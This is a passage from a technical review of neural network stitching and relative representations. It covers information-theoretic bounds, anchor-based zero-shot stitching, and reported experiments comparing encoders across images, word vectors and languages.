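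The converse is false as stated. The proof shows that a perfect stitch leaves no more uncertainty about the label than $Z_2$ does, but the next step, that $Z_2$ adds nothing to $Z_1$, doesn't follow, because two representations can have equal amounts of information without having the same information. Suppose the task is to tell animals from vehicles, and the two are equally common. The sender encodes a guess from the left half of the picture and the receiver a guess from the right half. Each guess is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Replacing one guess with the other leaves the loss at 0.47 bits, so the stitch is perfect in both directions. But the two guesses together leave only 0.26 bits of uncertainty. Each representation adds 0.21 bits to the other, so by the paper's definition they are not functionally similar.

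A weaker statement survives:

$$I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) \;\le\; H(Y \mid Z_1) \;\le\; \mathrm{CE}.$$

$Z_2$ cannot add more information about the label than the uncertainty that $Z_1$ leaves. If the hybrid's loss is 0.30 bits, the receiver's representation can add at most 0.30 bits to the sender's. The published equivalence is therefore nearly true on a task that the hybrid solves almost perfectly. On a hard task with a large remaining loss, the two representations could differ much more in the information they carry about the label, even if the stitch is perfect.

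### Information that the receiver can use

These results allow the connector to be any function, in which case label information hardly distinguishes one layer from another. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a variable can increase its information about the label, so the raw pixels have at least as much as any layer. Pimentel and colleagues make the same point about BERT, an early transformer language model, whose activations have no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself.

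They also conclude that a researcher who wants to estimate label information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. By that standard, a connector that learns the task is not a problem, because it can't create label information that the sender lacks. Keeping the connector simple makes sense only if we care how easily the receiver can extract the information.

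*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) provides a measure for this. We fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest cross-entropy that any of them achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{h \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 h(Y \mid Z)\big].$$

The usable information in $Z$ is how much seeing $Z$ lowers this uncertainty. Computation can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does for a reader who can't break the code. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that two representations related by a one-to-one map are then equally useful.

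Choi and colleagues used a linear probe to estimate how much information each layer of a 24-layer speech model held about which word a speaker had said. The estimate was highest in the middle layers, although the true information can't rise with depth. When they instead used all the remaining layers as the probe and retrained them, the estimate was higher at every depth, because the linear probe had missed information present in nonlinear form.

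In a stitching test, the permitted predictors are the receiver's later layers, either on their own activations or behind a connector from the family $\mathcal{S}$. For this choice of $\mathcal{V}$, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\; \inf_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{CE}\big(g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}\big) - \mathrm{CE}(g)\Big).$$

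The left-hand side is the usable information that the receiver's representation adds to the sender's. The right-hand side is the stitching penalty in cross-entropy, with negative values set to zero. If the intact receiver has a loss of 0.30 bits and the best hybrid 0.45, the gap is 0.15 bits. Training a connector on cross-entropy therefore estimates this gap.

The result follows almost directly from the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, whose predictors read either $Z_1$ or $Z_2$ but never both. In the example of the two half-pictures, the gap is zero in both directions even though each side could add 0.21 bits. The gap is also specific to one receiver and one family of connectors, which the paper treats as choices the researcher has to make.

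Its experiments measure similarity by relative accuracy instead of cross-entropy and take the lower score of the two stitching directions. The two directions often gave similar scores, but for many pairs of layers the scores were very different. When each representation could reconstruct the other almost perfectly, relative accuracy was nearly always above 0.95. It was often that high even when reconstruction was poor, so close activations are sufficient for a good stitch but not necessary. All the models were supervised image classifiers, and none was a transformer.

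### From aligned activations to a good stitch

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, turn that sufficiency into a bound. They measure a network's error by its risk $\mathcal{R}$, the expected squared distance between its output and the target. They assume that the connector is a matrix $S$ and that the receiver's later layers are $\kappa$-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the activation by some distance moves the output by at most $\kappa$ times as much. Let

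$$A = \min_S \; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S f_{\le i}(x) - g_{\le j}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

be the error that remains when we predict the receiver's activations from the sender's as well as a matrix can. This is the quantity that direct matching minimises. The connector that achieves it changes the receiver's output by at most $\kappa\sqrt{A}$ in root mean square, and that change adds at most this much to the receiver's own error:

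$$\sqrt{\mathcal{R}_{\text{hybrid}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathcal{R}_g} + \kappa\sqrt{A}.$$

If $\mathcal{R}_g = 0.04$, $A = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 2$, the hybrid's risk is at most $(0.2 + 0.2)^2 = 0.16$. With $\kappa = 10$, the bound rises to 1.44. Deep receivers can have large constants because the constants of successive layers multiply. For example, ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5 may together stretch them by a factor of up to 58. In Mai and colleagues' hybrids, small errors at an early cut grew as they passed through the receiver.

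Insulla and colleagues state the result as a bound in terms of kernel alignment, which becomes CKA when we first subtract the mean from the activations. But a CKA close to 1 does not guarantee a small bound. CKA squares the variances, which makes the contribution of many small ones negligible, while $A$ adds them up. Suppose the receiver's activations have variance 10 in one direction and 0.1 in each of a hundred others, and the sender encodes only the first direction. The CKA is $10/\sqrt{10^2 + 100 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.995$, yet $A$ is 10, half of the total variance.

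The theorem does not cover cross-entropy or accuracy, and it concerns the best matrix, not the one that training finds. It also works in only one direction because, as Insulla and colleagues note, representations can be similar in the stitching sense without being aligned. They prove that if the receiver contributes only a linear layer, the best hybrid's error equals the sender's own, regardless of alignment. This agrees with McNeely-White and colleagues' result for the last layer.

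### What a failed stitch proves

The bound in bits gives no conclusion when the loss is high. A cross-entropy of 3 bits on ten classes guarantees 0.32 bits of label information, but the sender may well have all 3.32. We can write the measured loss of a hybrid with a trained connector $\hat{T}$ as a sum of three terms:

$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat{T}) = \underbrace{H(Y \mid Z_1)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{\inf_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{CE}(T) - H(Y \mid Z_1)}_{\text{unusable information}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{T}) - \inf_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{CE}(T)}_{\text{training shortfall}}.$$

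A failed stitch shows that the sum is large, but not which term is responsible.

Balogh and Jelasity reject task-loss matching as a measure of similarity but still consider it suitable for showing a "lack of functional similarity". Athanasiadis and colleagues call task-loss matching potentially too forgiving and direct matching too penalising, so failure under task-loss matching is stronger evidence of dissimilarity than failure under direct matching.

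Smith and colleagues disagree. They argue that a stitch may fail because training did not find a good map, even though one exists, and they conclude that nothing meaningful can be inferred from whether networks stitch. Training may have missed a good map in their own experiments, where clustered noise failed to stitch at the ImageNet network's two earliest cuts after the connector was trained briefly and without tuning.

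Balogh and Jelasity's position holds only if the training shortfall is small. Even then, we can conclude only that no connector in the chosen family makes the sender's representation usable by this receiver. The sender may still have the information, as one of their own stitches shows. When they fed the activations of a ResNet-18's first block into the layers after its eighth, relative accuracy fell to 0.40. The network computes the eighth block's activations from the first block's, so the first block's must contain at least as much label information, but not in a form that an affine connector and a final classifier could use.

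Smith and colleagues' objection holds only if the shortfall is large or unknown, and how plausible that is depends on the cut. Just before a linear classifier, the loss is convex in the connector, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and a failure there is good evidence of incompatibility. At earlier cuts we have to rely on repeated attempts, such as Csiszárik and colleagues' 50 random starts. The objection was decisive for Mai and colleagues' hybrid cut after block 2, where a better-prepared connector about doubled the accuracy. Dismissing every failed stitch goes too far, but each failure remains provisional because a single better connector can overturn it.

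The sender's own performance helps to separate missing information from the other causes. If the intact sender has a loss of 0.3 bits on the same task, then $H(Y \mid Z_1)$ is at most 0.3 bits. If the hybrid's loss is 2 bits, at least 1.7 bits must come from the connector family, the receiver or the training. VGG-16 alone classifies most photographs correctly, so it had most of the information that the hybrids needed when Lenc and Vedaldi failed to stitch it into ResNet-50. This reasoning doesn't apply to Smith and colleagues' failed stitch from the Stylized network into the ImageNet network, because that sender did poorly even on its own pictures.

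Sometimes we can prove that no connector will fully work. Suppose a sender gives every picture from two of ten equally common classes the same activations. For those pictures, a fifth of the total, the activations leave one bit of uncertainty about the class. Every hybrid built on that sender then has a cross-entropy of at least 0.2 bits and an accuracy of at most 90%, however long its connector trains.

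## Relative representations: stitching without a trained connector

Most of the doubts about stitching concern the training of the connector. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues avoided training one in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022, presented at ICLR 2023). They described each input by its similarity to a fixed list of other inputs, and assumed that these similarities stay the same from one network to another even though the coordinates change.

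They illustrate the assumption with an autoencoder that compresses handwritten digits into two numbers, so the whole representation space can be shown in a flat plot. Each training run placed the points differently, but the distances between them stayed about the same, as if a single cloud of points had been rotated or reflected.

### Anchors and cosines

The inputs on the fixed list are the anchors. For two vectors $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

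$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

It is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Write $f(x)$ for the output of the sender's encoder, meaning its layers up to the cut. With anchors $a_1, \dots, a_K$, the relative representation of an input $x$ is

$$r_f(x) = \big(\cos(f(x), f(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \cos(f(x), f(a_K))\big).$$

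Moschella and colleagues call the ordinary vector $f(x)$ the absolute representation. Zero-shot stitching then takes four steps:

1. Choose $K$ inputs as anchors and fix their order.
2. Run the anchors through both encoders. Each network then has its own $K$ anchor vectors, and the two networks' vectors may have different numbers of coordinates.
3. Convert the receiver's encodings of its training data to relative coordinates, using the receiver's anchor vectors, and train a decoder for the task on these coordinates.
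4. For a new input, run the sender's encoder, compute the cosines with the sender's anchor vectors, and pass the $K$ numbers to the receiver's decoder.

The method counts as zero-shot because the fourth step involves no training, but the third step does. The later layers of an ordinary network take that network's own coordinates as input, so a list of cosines would produce nonsense even if it had the right length. The decoder must therefore have learned its task from relative coordinates, and two existing networks can't just swap halves. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), describes this as a drawback of the method. The benefit is that each encoder needs only one decoder. Four encoders need four decoders to cover all twelve pairings between different networks, whereas ordinary stitching would need twelve trained connectors.

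If the two networks take different kinds of input, such as English and French text, they can't encode the same anchors. They can instead use parallel anchors, which are pairs of inputs known to correspond, such as a sentence and its translation. Each network encodes its own half of every pair.

### A rotation, a shear and a shift

With anchors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the point $(0.6, 0.8)$ has relative coordinates that are also $(0.6, 0.8)$, because all three vectors have length 1 and so their cosines equal their dot products.

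Now rotate the space by 90 degrees anticlockwise and scale it by 3. The anchors move to $(0, 3)$ and $(-3, 0)$, and the point to $(-2.4, 1.8)$. The new cosines are

$$\frac{1.8 \times 3}{3 \times 3} = 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(-2.4) \times (-3)}{3 \times 3} = 0.8,$$

so the relative coordinates have not changed. The same is true for any orthogonal matrix $Q$ and positive scale $c$, because $(cQu)^\top(cQv) = c^2\,u^\top v$ and the two lengths contribute another factor $c^2$ that cancels it.

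A shear that sends every $(x, y)$ to $(x + y, y)$ gives a different result. The anchors become $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the point becomes $(1.4, 0.8)$, and its relative coordinates are now about $(0.87, 0.96)$. A decoder that had learned to answer "yes" when the first relative coordinate exceeds 0.7 would change its answer, although the input is the same. A trained affine connector would undo the shear exactly by sending $(x, y)$ to $(x - y, y)$.

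An invertible linear map $B$ preserves the cosine of every pair of vectors only if $B^\top B = c^2 I$, that is, only if it is an orthogonal map with a uniform rescaling. Stitching with relative representations therefore assumes that two networks' encodings differ only by such a map, which is a much stricter assumption than affine connectors make. It is plausible for two training runs of the same design, since Csiszárik and colleagues found that orthogonal maps matched such networks' later layers as accurately as general linear ones. Moschella's doctoral thesis, *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), reports that pretrained encoders differ mostly by an orthogonal map, but that separately trained image autoencoders differ by a more general transformation. He also cautions that the relationship holds only in the parts of the space where the data lie, so it may break down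 on unfamiliar inputs.

Cosines also change when every point shifts by the same vector. If we add $(1, 1)$ to the original point and anchors, the relative coordinates become about $(0.93, 0.97)$. Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation inside networks to keep activations centred. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, doubt that this is enough for transformers, whose encodings often lie in a narrow cone and vary much more in some directions than in others.

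Cosines also discard some information. The points $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(6, 8)$ have the same relative coordinates, and Svendsen and colleagues note that length can carry useful information, such as how confidently a feature is present. The number of anchors matters too. Let $\hat{A}$ be the matrix whose rows are the sender's anchor vectors, each scaled to length 1. Then

$$r_f(x) = \hat{A}\,\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert},$$

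so the relative representation is a fixed linear map applied to the rescaled activation. If the anchors span the whole space, the direction of $f(x)$ can be recovered from it. With fewer anchors than coordinates, some directions are lost.

Moschella and colleagues trained the same image classifiers with and without relative coordinates. The scores differed by less than 0.2 points on the easier tasks, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the classifiers scored 66.7 with relative coordinates and 68.9 with absolute ones. Moschella's thesis leaves open what other information relative coordinates discard.

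### Two sets of word vectors

Moschella and colleagues first compared word vectors without stitching. They used vectors that others had trained on different texts with FastText and Word2Vec, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. They picked about 20,000 words that both sets contained and chose 300 of the shared words at random as anchors. The cosine between a word's FastText and Word2Vec vectors averaged 0.01, while the cosine between its two relative representations averaged 0.86.

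They also tested whether a word's counterpart in the other set was its nearest neighbour there. They scored this by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the counterpart's position in the list of neighbours, which is 1 if the counterpart always comes first. With relative representations, the score was 0.94 from FastText to Word2Vec and 0.98 in the other direction, but with absolute vectors it was 0.

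The neighbourhoods agreed less well. Each word's score was the number of neighbours shared by its two lists of ten, divided by the number of different words on the lists. The scores averaged 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other, or about five or six shared neighbours out of ten. The original paper describes this as neighbourhoods matching exactly 34% and 39% of the time, which Maiorca's thesis corrects to average overlap. The thesis also reports that the cosines between pairs of words before and after the conversion have a correlation of about 0.79 for FastText and 0.78 for Word2Vec, so the conversion noticeably alters each set's geometry.

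The same test on images shows that a high cosine can be misleading. Moschella and colleagues compared two vision transformers, ViT-base and ViT-small, on CIFAR-10 photographs with 500 anchors. The two networks' relative representations of the same photograph had an average cosine of 0.97, higher than for the words, but the mean reciprocal rank was only 0.27 in one direction and 0.30 in the other. This is probably because most relative representations in these networks are close to one another, so those of two different photographs are nearly as similar as those of the same one.

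### Autoencoders with swapped halves

In the reconstruction experiment, Moschella and colleagues trained plain and variational autoencoders on four image datasets, with five random seeds each. A variational autoencoder is also trained to keep its codes close to a fixed distribution, so that most codes decode into a realistic image. One version of each autoencoder passed absolute codes to its decoder. The other passed relative codes, made of cosines with 500 anchors, throughout training. The researchers then joined encoders and decoders from different seeds. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions in thousandths, averaged over the four datasets.

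| Autoencoder | Decoder from the same run | Decoder from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, absolute | 1.58 | 100.56 |
| Plain, relative | 2.78 | 8.16 |
| Variational, absolute | 2.84 | 91.27 |
| Variational, relative | 5.22 | 14.97 |

With absolute codes, the swapped decoders produced the wrong image, although the variational autoencoders' images were wrong but believable. According to Maiorca's thesis, relative codes reduced the error of the swapped pairs by a factor of 5 to 35, depending on the dataset and the type of autoencoder. The original paper had claimed a reduction of up to two orders of magnitude.

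Swapping roughly tripled the reconstruction error, although Moschella and colleagues describe the stitched reconstructions as almost indistinguishable from the others. Training with relative codes also nearly doubled the error of the unswapped autoencoders. For plain autoencoders on CIFAR-100, the swapped error was 18.03 with a standard deviation of 12.46, so some pairs of runs must have fitted together much worse than others. These networks were trained with relative codes from the start, so the results don't show whether networks trained in the usual way learn the same angles.

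### Frozen image encoders

The tests on pretrained encoders come closer to answering that question, because nobody had trained the encoders with relative coordinates in mind. Moschella and colleagues used four image encoders: RexNet, which is convolutional, two pure vision transformers (ViT-base and ViT-small), and a hybrid that puts a transformer on top of a ResNet-50. They kept the encoders frozen and trained only the decoders, which were classifiers. The table gives F1 scores for sorting CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad groups. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases found, and can be read roughly like accuracy.

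| Decoder trained with | RexNet encoder | ViT-base encoder | Hybrid encoder | ViT-small encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet | 80.2 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 59.8 |
| ViT-base | 76.8 | 91.9 | 81.4 | 84.3 |
| Hybrid | 79.8 | 84.5 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| ViT-small | 75.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 | 88.9 |

For comparison, they swapped absolute representations between ViT-base and the hybrid, the only two encoders whose vectors have the same length (768 numbers). The scores were 6.2 and 4.7, about what guessing among 20 groups would give. Relative coordinates raised them to 81.4 and 84.5 without any fitting between the two encoders.

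Results were much worse on ImageNet, a finer task with 1,000 classes. Decoders scored between 72.6 and 81.9 with the encoder they had trained with, but between 30.8 and 62.2 with a different one. This stitching penalty is large, though the scores are still far above the 0.1 or so expected from guessing. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) reports a similar decline for the cosine method across a set of vision foundation models, with average scores of 0.907 on CIFAR-10, 0.775 on CIFAR-100 and 0.549 on ImageNet. The average was only 0.384 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with ten classes, so the number of classes is not the only difficulty.

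The drop on CIFAR-100 was largest for the decoder trained with RexNet. Moschella and colleagues suggested that this might be because RexNet's vectors have 1,280 numbers, more than there were anchors. Svendsen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 random anchors, fewer than the vector length of any of the four encoders. RexNet still stood out, so a shortage of anchors is probably not the main reason. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers may matter more.

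The two papers disagree, however, about which direction of stitching with RexNet works badly. Moschella and colleagues found that transformer encoders did badly with RexNet's decoder (53 to 60), while RexNet's encoder did fairly well with the transformers' decoders (75 to 80). Svendsen and colleagues found that transformer encoders scored 71 to 78 with RexNet's decoder, while RexNet's encoder did badly with the transformers' decoders (53 to 57). The numbers would nearly agree if one of the papers had swapped the labels "encoder" and "decoder" in its table. Until someone settles this, we can't tell from these results which of the two representations covers the other.

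### Reviews in other languages

Moschella and colleagues tested stitching across languages, using four RoBERTa language models pretrained separately on English, Spanish, French and Japanese. The task was to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They obtained one set of parallel anchors by running English reviews through Google's translation service, and another by taking 768 sentences from a collection of matching Wikipedia sentences in the four languages. The table shows how well a decoder trained only on English reviews classified reviews in each language.

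| Language of the reviews | Absolute | Relative, translated anchors | Relative, Wikipedia anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

The Wikipedia anchors worked fairly well although they are not reviews, so anchors don't have to come from the task's own data. But the fit was weaker for Japanese. In the opposite direction, with a decoder trained on Japanese reviews with Wikipedia anchors, Spanish reviews scored only 58.5, when guessing would score about 50.

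In a harder version of the task, the decoder predicts the exact number of stars, from one to five. The English decoder scored 61.2 on English reviews. With translated anchors, it scored 51.7 on Spanish reviews, 49.2 on French and 37.3 on Japanese. A classifier trained on English encodings from XLM-R, a model pretrained on many languages, scored between 58 and 60 on the other three languages without relative coordinates. Joint pretraining thus gave more compatible representations than matching angles between separate models did.

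Moschella and colleagues also stitched together pairs drawn from four English encoders of different designs. On a task of sorting questions into six types, stitching lowered the average score from 88.1 to 75.9 with relative representations, while stitching with absolute representations scored 21.5. On a task with 14 topics, the average for relative representations fell from 97.4 to 80.5, but the standard deviation was 21 points, which suggests that some pairs hardly worked.

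Svendsen and colleagues repeated the cross-language test with BERT models for five languages and 300 random anchors. French reviews scored 92.1 with the French decoder and only 67 to 69 with the other decoders. With optimised anchors and a different similarity function, the same frozen encoders reached about 90 to 92. The encoders must therefore have already contained the sentiment information, and most of the loss came from the choice of anchors and cosine similarity.

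### Similar spaces and good performance

Moschella and colleagues also proposed relative representations as a way of judging a neural network without labels. They tested this on Cora, a set of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to sort the papers into seven subjects. They trained one reference model that did this well, then about 2,000 others that varied in random seed, training time, depth and other settings. They converted each model's encodings to relative coordinates with 300 random anchors. They then scored each model by the cosine similarity between its relative representation of a paper and the reference model's, averaged over the papers.

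The better models tended to be more similar to the reference. Accuracy and similarity also rose together during training, and the researchers report a mean Pearson correlation of 0.955 after excluding models whose accuracy never reached 0.5. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure appears to average correlations over the course of each model's training. A network learning the task from random weights will usually gain accuracy and move closer to a good model at the same time. The reference had trained for 500 epochs and the others for 10 to 50, so part of the link may reflect how long each model had trained. And a model that solved the task well in a different way would get a low similarity score.

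### What zero-shot success adds

A trained connector can score well by adapting to the task. That can't happen in zero-shot stitching, because nothing is fitted to the pair of networks. The decoder is trained before it receives any of the sender's representations, and the anchors fix which reference points correspond. If the hybrid of ViT-base and the ResNet transformer scores over 80 where a direct swap scores about 5, the two encoders must already place the photographs at similar angles to the anchors.

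But two networks can produce similar angles from different information. Suppose each network gathers the inputs of ten classes into ten tight clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another, and we take one anchor from each class. In both networks, an input from the third class then has relative coordinates close to 1 for the third anchor and close to 0 for the other nine, whatever features the clusters are based on. Smith and colleagues' colour network and digit network could both fit this description on pictures in which every colour goes with one digit. The colour encoder would then work with the digit network's relative decoder, although the two networks rely on different cues.

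Random vectors like Smith and colleagues' clustered noise would also pass the test. Suppose an "encoder" gives every input, including the anchors, a random vector for its class plus a little noise. Two vectors of 512 independent random numbers with mean zero typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.04$, so the vectors for different classes are nearly at right angles. This argument concerns an idealised case and nobody has run it as an experiment here, but it shows that clustering remains a problem even without a trained connector.

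The experiments on pretrained encoders also compare only the final encodings, with a classifier as the decoder. Moschella and colleagues leave stitching at several layers to future work. Their photograph test suggests that two networks can be compatible at the level of classes but encode individual pictures differently. ViT-base and ViT-small could exchange decoders and score above 80 on 20 broad groups, but a photograph's encoding in one network was often not closest to the same photograph's encoding in the other.

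A failed zero-shot stitch is weaker evidence of incompatibility than a failed trained one, because a shear or shift of the whole space is enough to make a zero-shot stitch fail, and a trained affine connector would correct either. The low ImageNet scores are therefore weak evidence that the four encoders represent photographs differently, since each encoder classified the same photographs well with its own decoder.

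## Choosing anchors and translating directly between representation spaces

A zero-shot stitch can fail because of its anchors or its similarity function, even if the two networks represent their inputs similarly. Researchers have therefore looked for better anchors and similarity functions. Some have also estimated a map between the two spaces directly from paired samples, instead of using relative coordinates.

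### The number and spread of the anchors

Using too few anchors discards much of what the encoder represents. *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations* (Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) repeated Moschella and colleagues' comparison of FastText and Word2Vec vectors using 15 anchors instead of 300. The mean reciprocal rank from FastText to Word2Vec fell from 0.94 to 0.11. The average cosine similarity between a word's two relative representations fell only from 0.86 to 0.85, so a high cosine similarity doesn't show that there are enough anchors.

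More anchors help only if they point in different directions. Take the anchors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.995, 0.1)$, which are less than 6 degrees apart. A point $(x_1, x_2)$ of length 1 has relative coordinates $r_1 = x_1$ and $r_2 = 0.995\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2$, so

$$x_2 = \frac{r_2 - 0.995\,r_1}{0.1}.$$

If the two networks' values of $r_2$ differ by 0.01, their values of $x_2$ differ by 0.1. With $(0, 1)$ as the second anchor, the difference in $x_2$ would also be 0.01. The condition number of the anchor matrix measures this sensitivity. It is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. It is 1 for perpendicular anchors of equal length and about 20 for the pair above.

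Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, remove anchors that point in nearly the same direction as others. They draw as many random anchors as the space has dimensions, then repeatedly keep the one least parallel to those already kept, stopping when all the remaining anchors are too close to the kept ones. On a task of sorting questions by type, their method worked best with few anchors and an anchor matrix with a low condition number. They leave open how many anchors suit a given task or dataset.

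### Finding 300 pairs from 15

Parallel anchors may be scarce when two networks take different kinds of input. Cannistraci and colleagues start from 15 known pairs and look for the other 285:

1. Choose 285 more anchors at random in the first space. Their partners in the second space are unknown, so begin with random vectors.
2. Compute the relative coordinates of all samples in both spaces. Use the Sinkhorn algorithm, which finds an approximate one-to-one matching between two sets, to guess which samples correspond.
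3. Adjust the second space's anchor vectors, keeping their length at 1, to reduce the squared difference between the relative coordinates of matched samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 (250 times for the words), then replace each anchor vector by the nearest real sample.

The table compares the result with those from using only the 15 known pairs and from using 300 true pairs. The first two rows give the mean reciprocal rank, and the last two give F1 scores for predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews.

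| Test | 15 pairs | 300 found from 15 | 300 true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, FastText to Word2Vec | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ViT-base to ViT-small | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Spanish reviews, English decoder | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| English reviews, Spanish decoder | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

On the words, the procedure's anchors scored higher than the true pairs. This is possible because the procedure tunes its anchors until the two sets of relative coordinates agree, while the true pairs are drawn at random. It also seems to tune them on the same 20,000 words used for scoring. On the photographs it matched the true pairs at best, and on the reviews it recovered just over half of the difference between 15 pairs and 300. Step 2 assumes that every sample has a counterpart in the other set, which is true for a shared vocabulary but only loosely true for reviews that different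 customers wrote in different languages.

### Combining several similarity functions

Shifting every encoding by the same vector changes the cosines between encodings but not the Euclidean distances, which triple when every encoding is tripled. The Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates) and the Chebyshev distance (the largest of them) stay the same when the encodings are shifted or the units are reordered, but can change when the encodings are rotated. Each function suits a different relationship between two networks, and nobody knows the relationship beforehand.

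Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *From Bricks to Bridges*, compared pretrained encoders after converting them with each of the four functions. The function that made the encoders most alike changed with the architecture and the dataset. This was true even of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which counts against the assumption that such networks differ mainly by a rotation. Their remedy is to use all four. For an encoding $z$, they compute four relative representations $r_1(z), \dots, r_4(z)$, pass each through its own small trained layer $\phi_k$, and add the results:

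$$r(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \phi_k\big(r_k(z)\big).$$

The layers $\phi_k$ train together with the relative decoder, before any stitching. The table shows the accuracy of zero-shot stitches with 1,280 random anchors.

| Task and encoder | Cosine | Euclidean | Manhattan | Chebyshev | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora papers, graph network | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Question types, ALBERT language model | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
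| CIFAR-100, CLIP image encoder | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet–transformer hybrid | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The combination's gain over the best single function is large only on Cora. Elsewhere its main benefit is that the researcher doesn't have to guess which function to use. Cannistraci and colleagues also report a stitching index, the stitched score divided by the score without stitching. On Cora the combination had a perfect index of 1.00, but so did the Chebyshev distance, whose accuracy of 0.12 is no better than guessing among seven subjects. The index therefore means little unless the unstitched model is good.

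Combining the four similarity measures can also lower accuracy. With RexNet as the encoder and a decoder trained on ViT-base, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 0.50 with cosines alone, 0.45 with the sum of all four, and 0.17 when an attention layer blended them. Fine-tuning only the attention layer's blending weights on the stitched model raised the 0.17 to 0.75, whereas fine-tuning the classifier raised it to 0.52. But a stitch trained on the pair is no longer zero-shot, and the objections to task-trained connectors apply to it.

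### Uneven embeddings and learned anchors

Svendsen and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to how cosines handle unevenly spread encodings. If all of a network's encodings share a large common component, their cosines with every anchor are high and nearly equal. If they vary far more along some directions than others, those directions largely determine the angles. Near the origin, even a tiny disturbance can greatly change a vector's direction.

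Instead of the cosine, they use a whitened inner product, which measures an encoding $x$ and an anchor $a$ against the spread of the network's own encodings:

$$s(x, a) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the encodings and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. If a second network's encodings are $Bx + c$ for an invertible matrix $B$, its mean is $B\mu + c$ and its covariance is $B\Sigma B^\top$. Its similarities are then

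$$(x-\mu)^\top B^\top (B \Sigma B^\top)^{-1} B (a - \mu) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu),$$

the same as the first network's. So the measure ignores every invertible affine map, as a trained affine connector does. In the shear example, suppose that the original encodings have mean zero and $\Sigma = I$. After the shear,

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the point $(1.4, 0.8)$ has similarities 0.6 and 0.8 with the anchors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, exactly as before the shear, whereas the cosines had changed. In practice, Svendsen and colleagues blend the measured covariance with a multiple of the identity to keep the inverse stable, which makes the invariance approximate.

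Anchors can also be learned, with each one a weighted average of the encodings of many "support" inputs. The weights are the same in every network, so the anchors still correspond. Averaging cancels some of the noise in individual encodings. Training spreads the anchors over the data, pushes them towards being at right angles to each other, and can also align the relative coordinates of the same input across several networks. This training does not involve the encoder used in the test.

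With random anchors and cosine similarities, the transformers' decoders scored only 53 to 57 on RexNet's encodings of CIFAR-100's 20 groups. Learned anchors and whitening raised this to about 78, compared with 81.6 for a classifier trained on RexNet's encodings. Most of the apparent mismatch between RexNet and the transformers therefore came from the method of comparison.

The gain was even larger for small language models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Svendsen and colleagues ran sentences built from templates through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma, then used one model's relative representation of each sentence to search for the same sentence among another model's. The correct sentence ranked first in at most 10% of cases with random anchors and cosine similarity, and in 82% to 96% with the new method. This is a limited test because template sentences are much more uniform than ordinary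 text.

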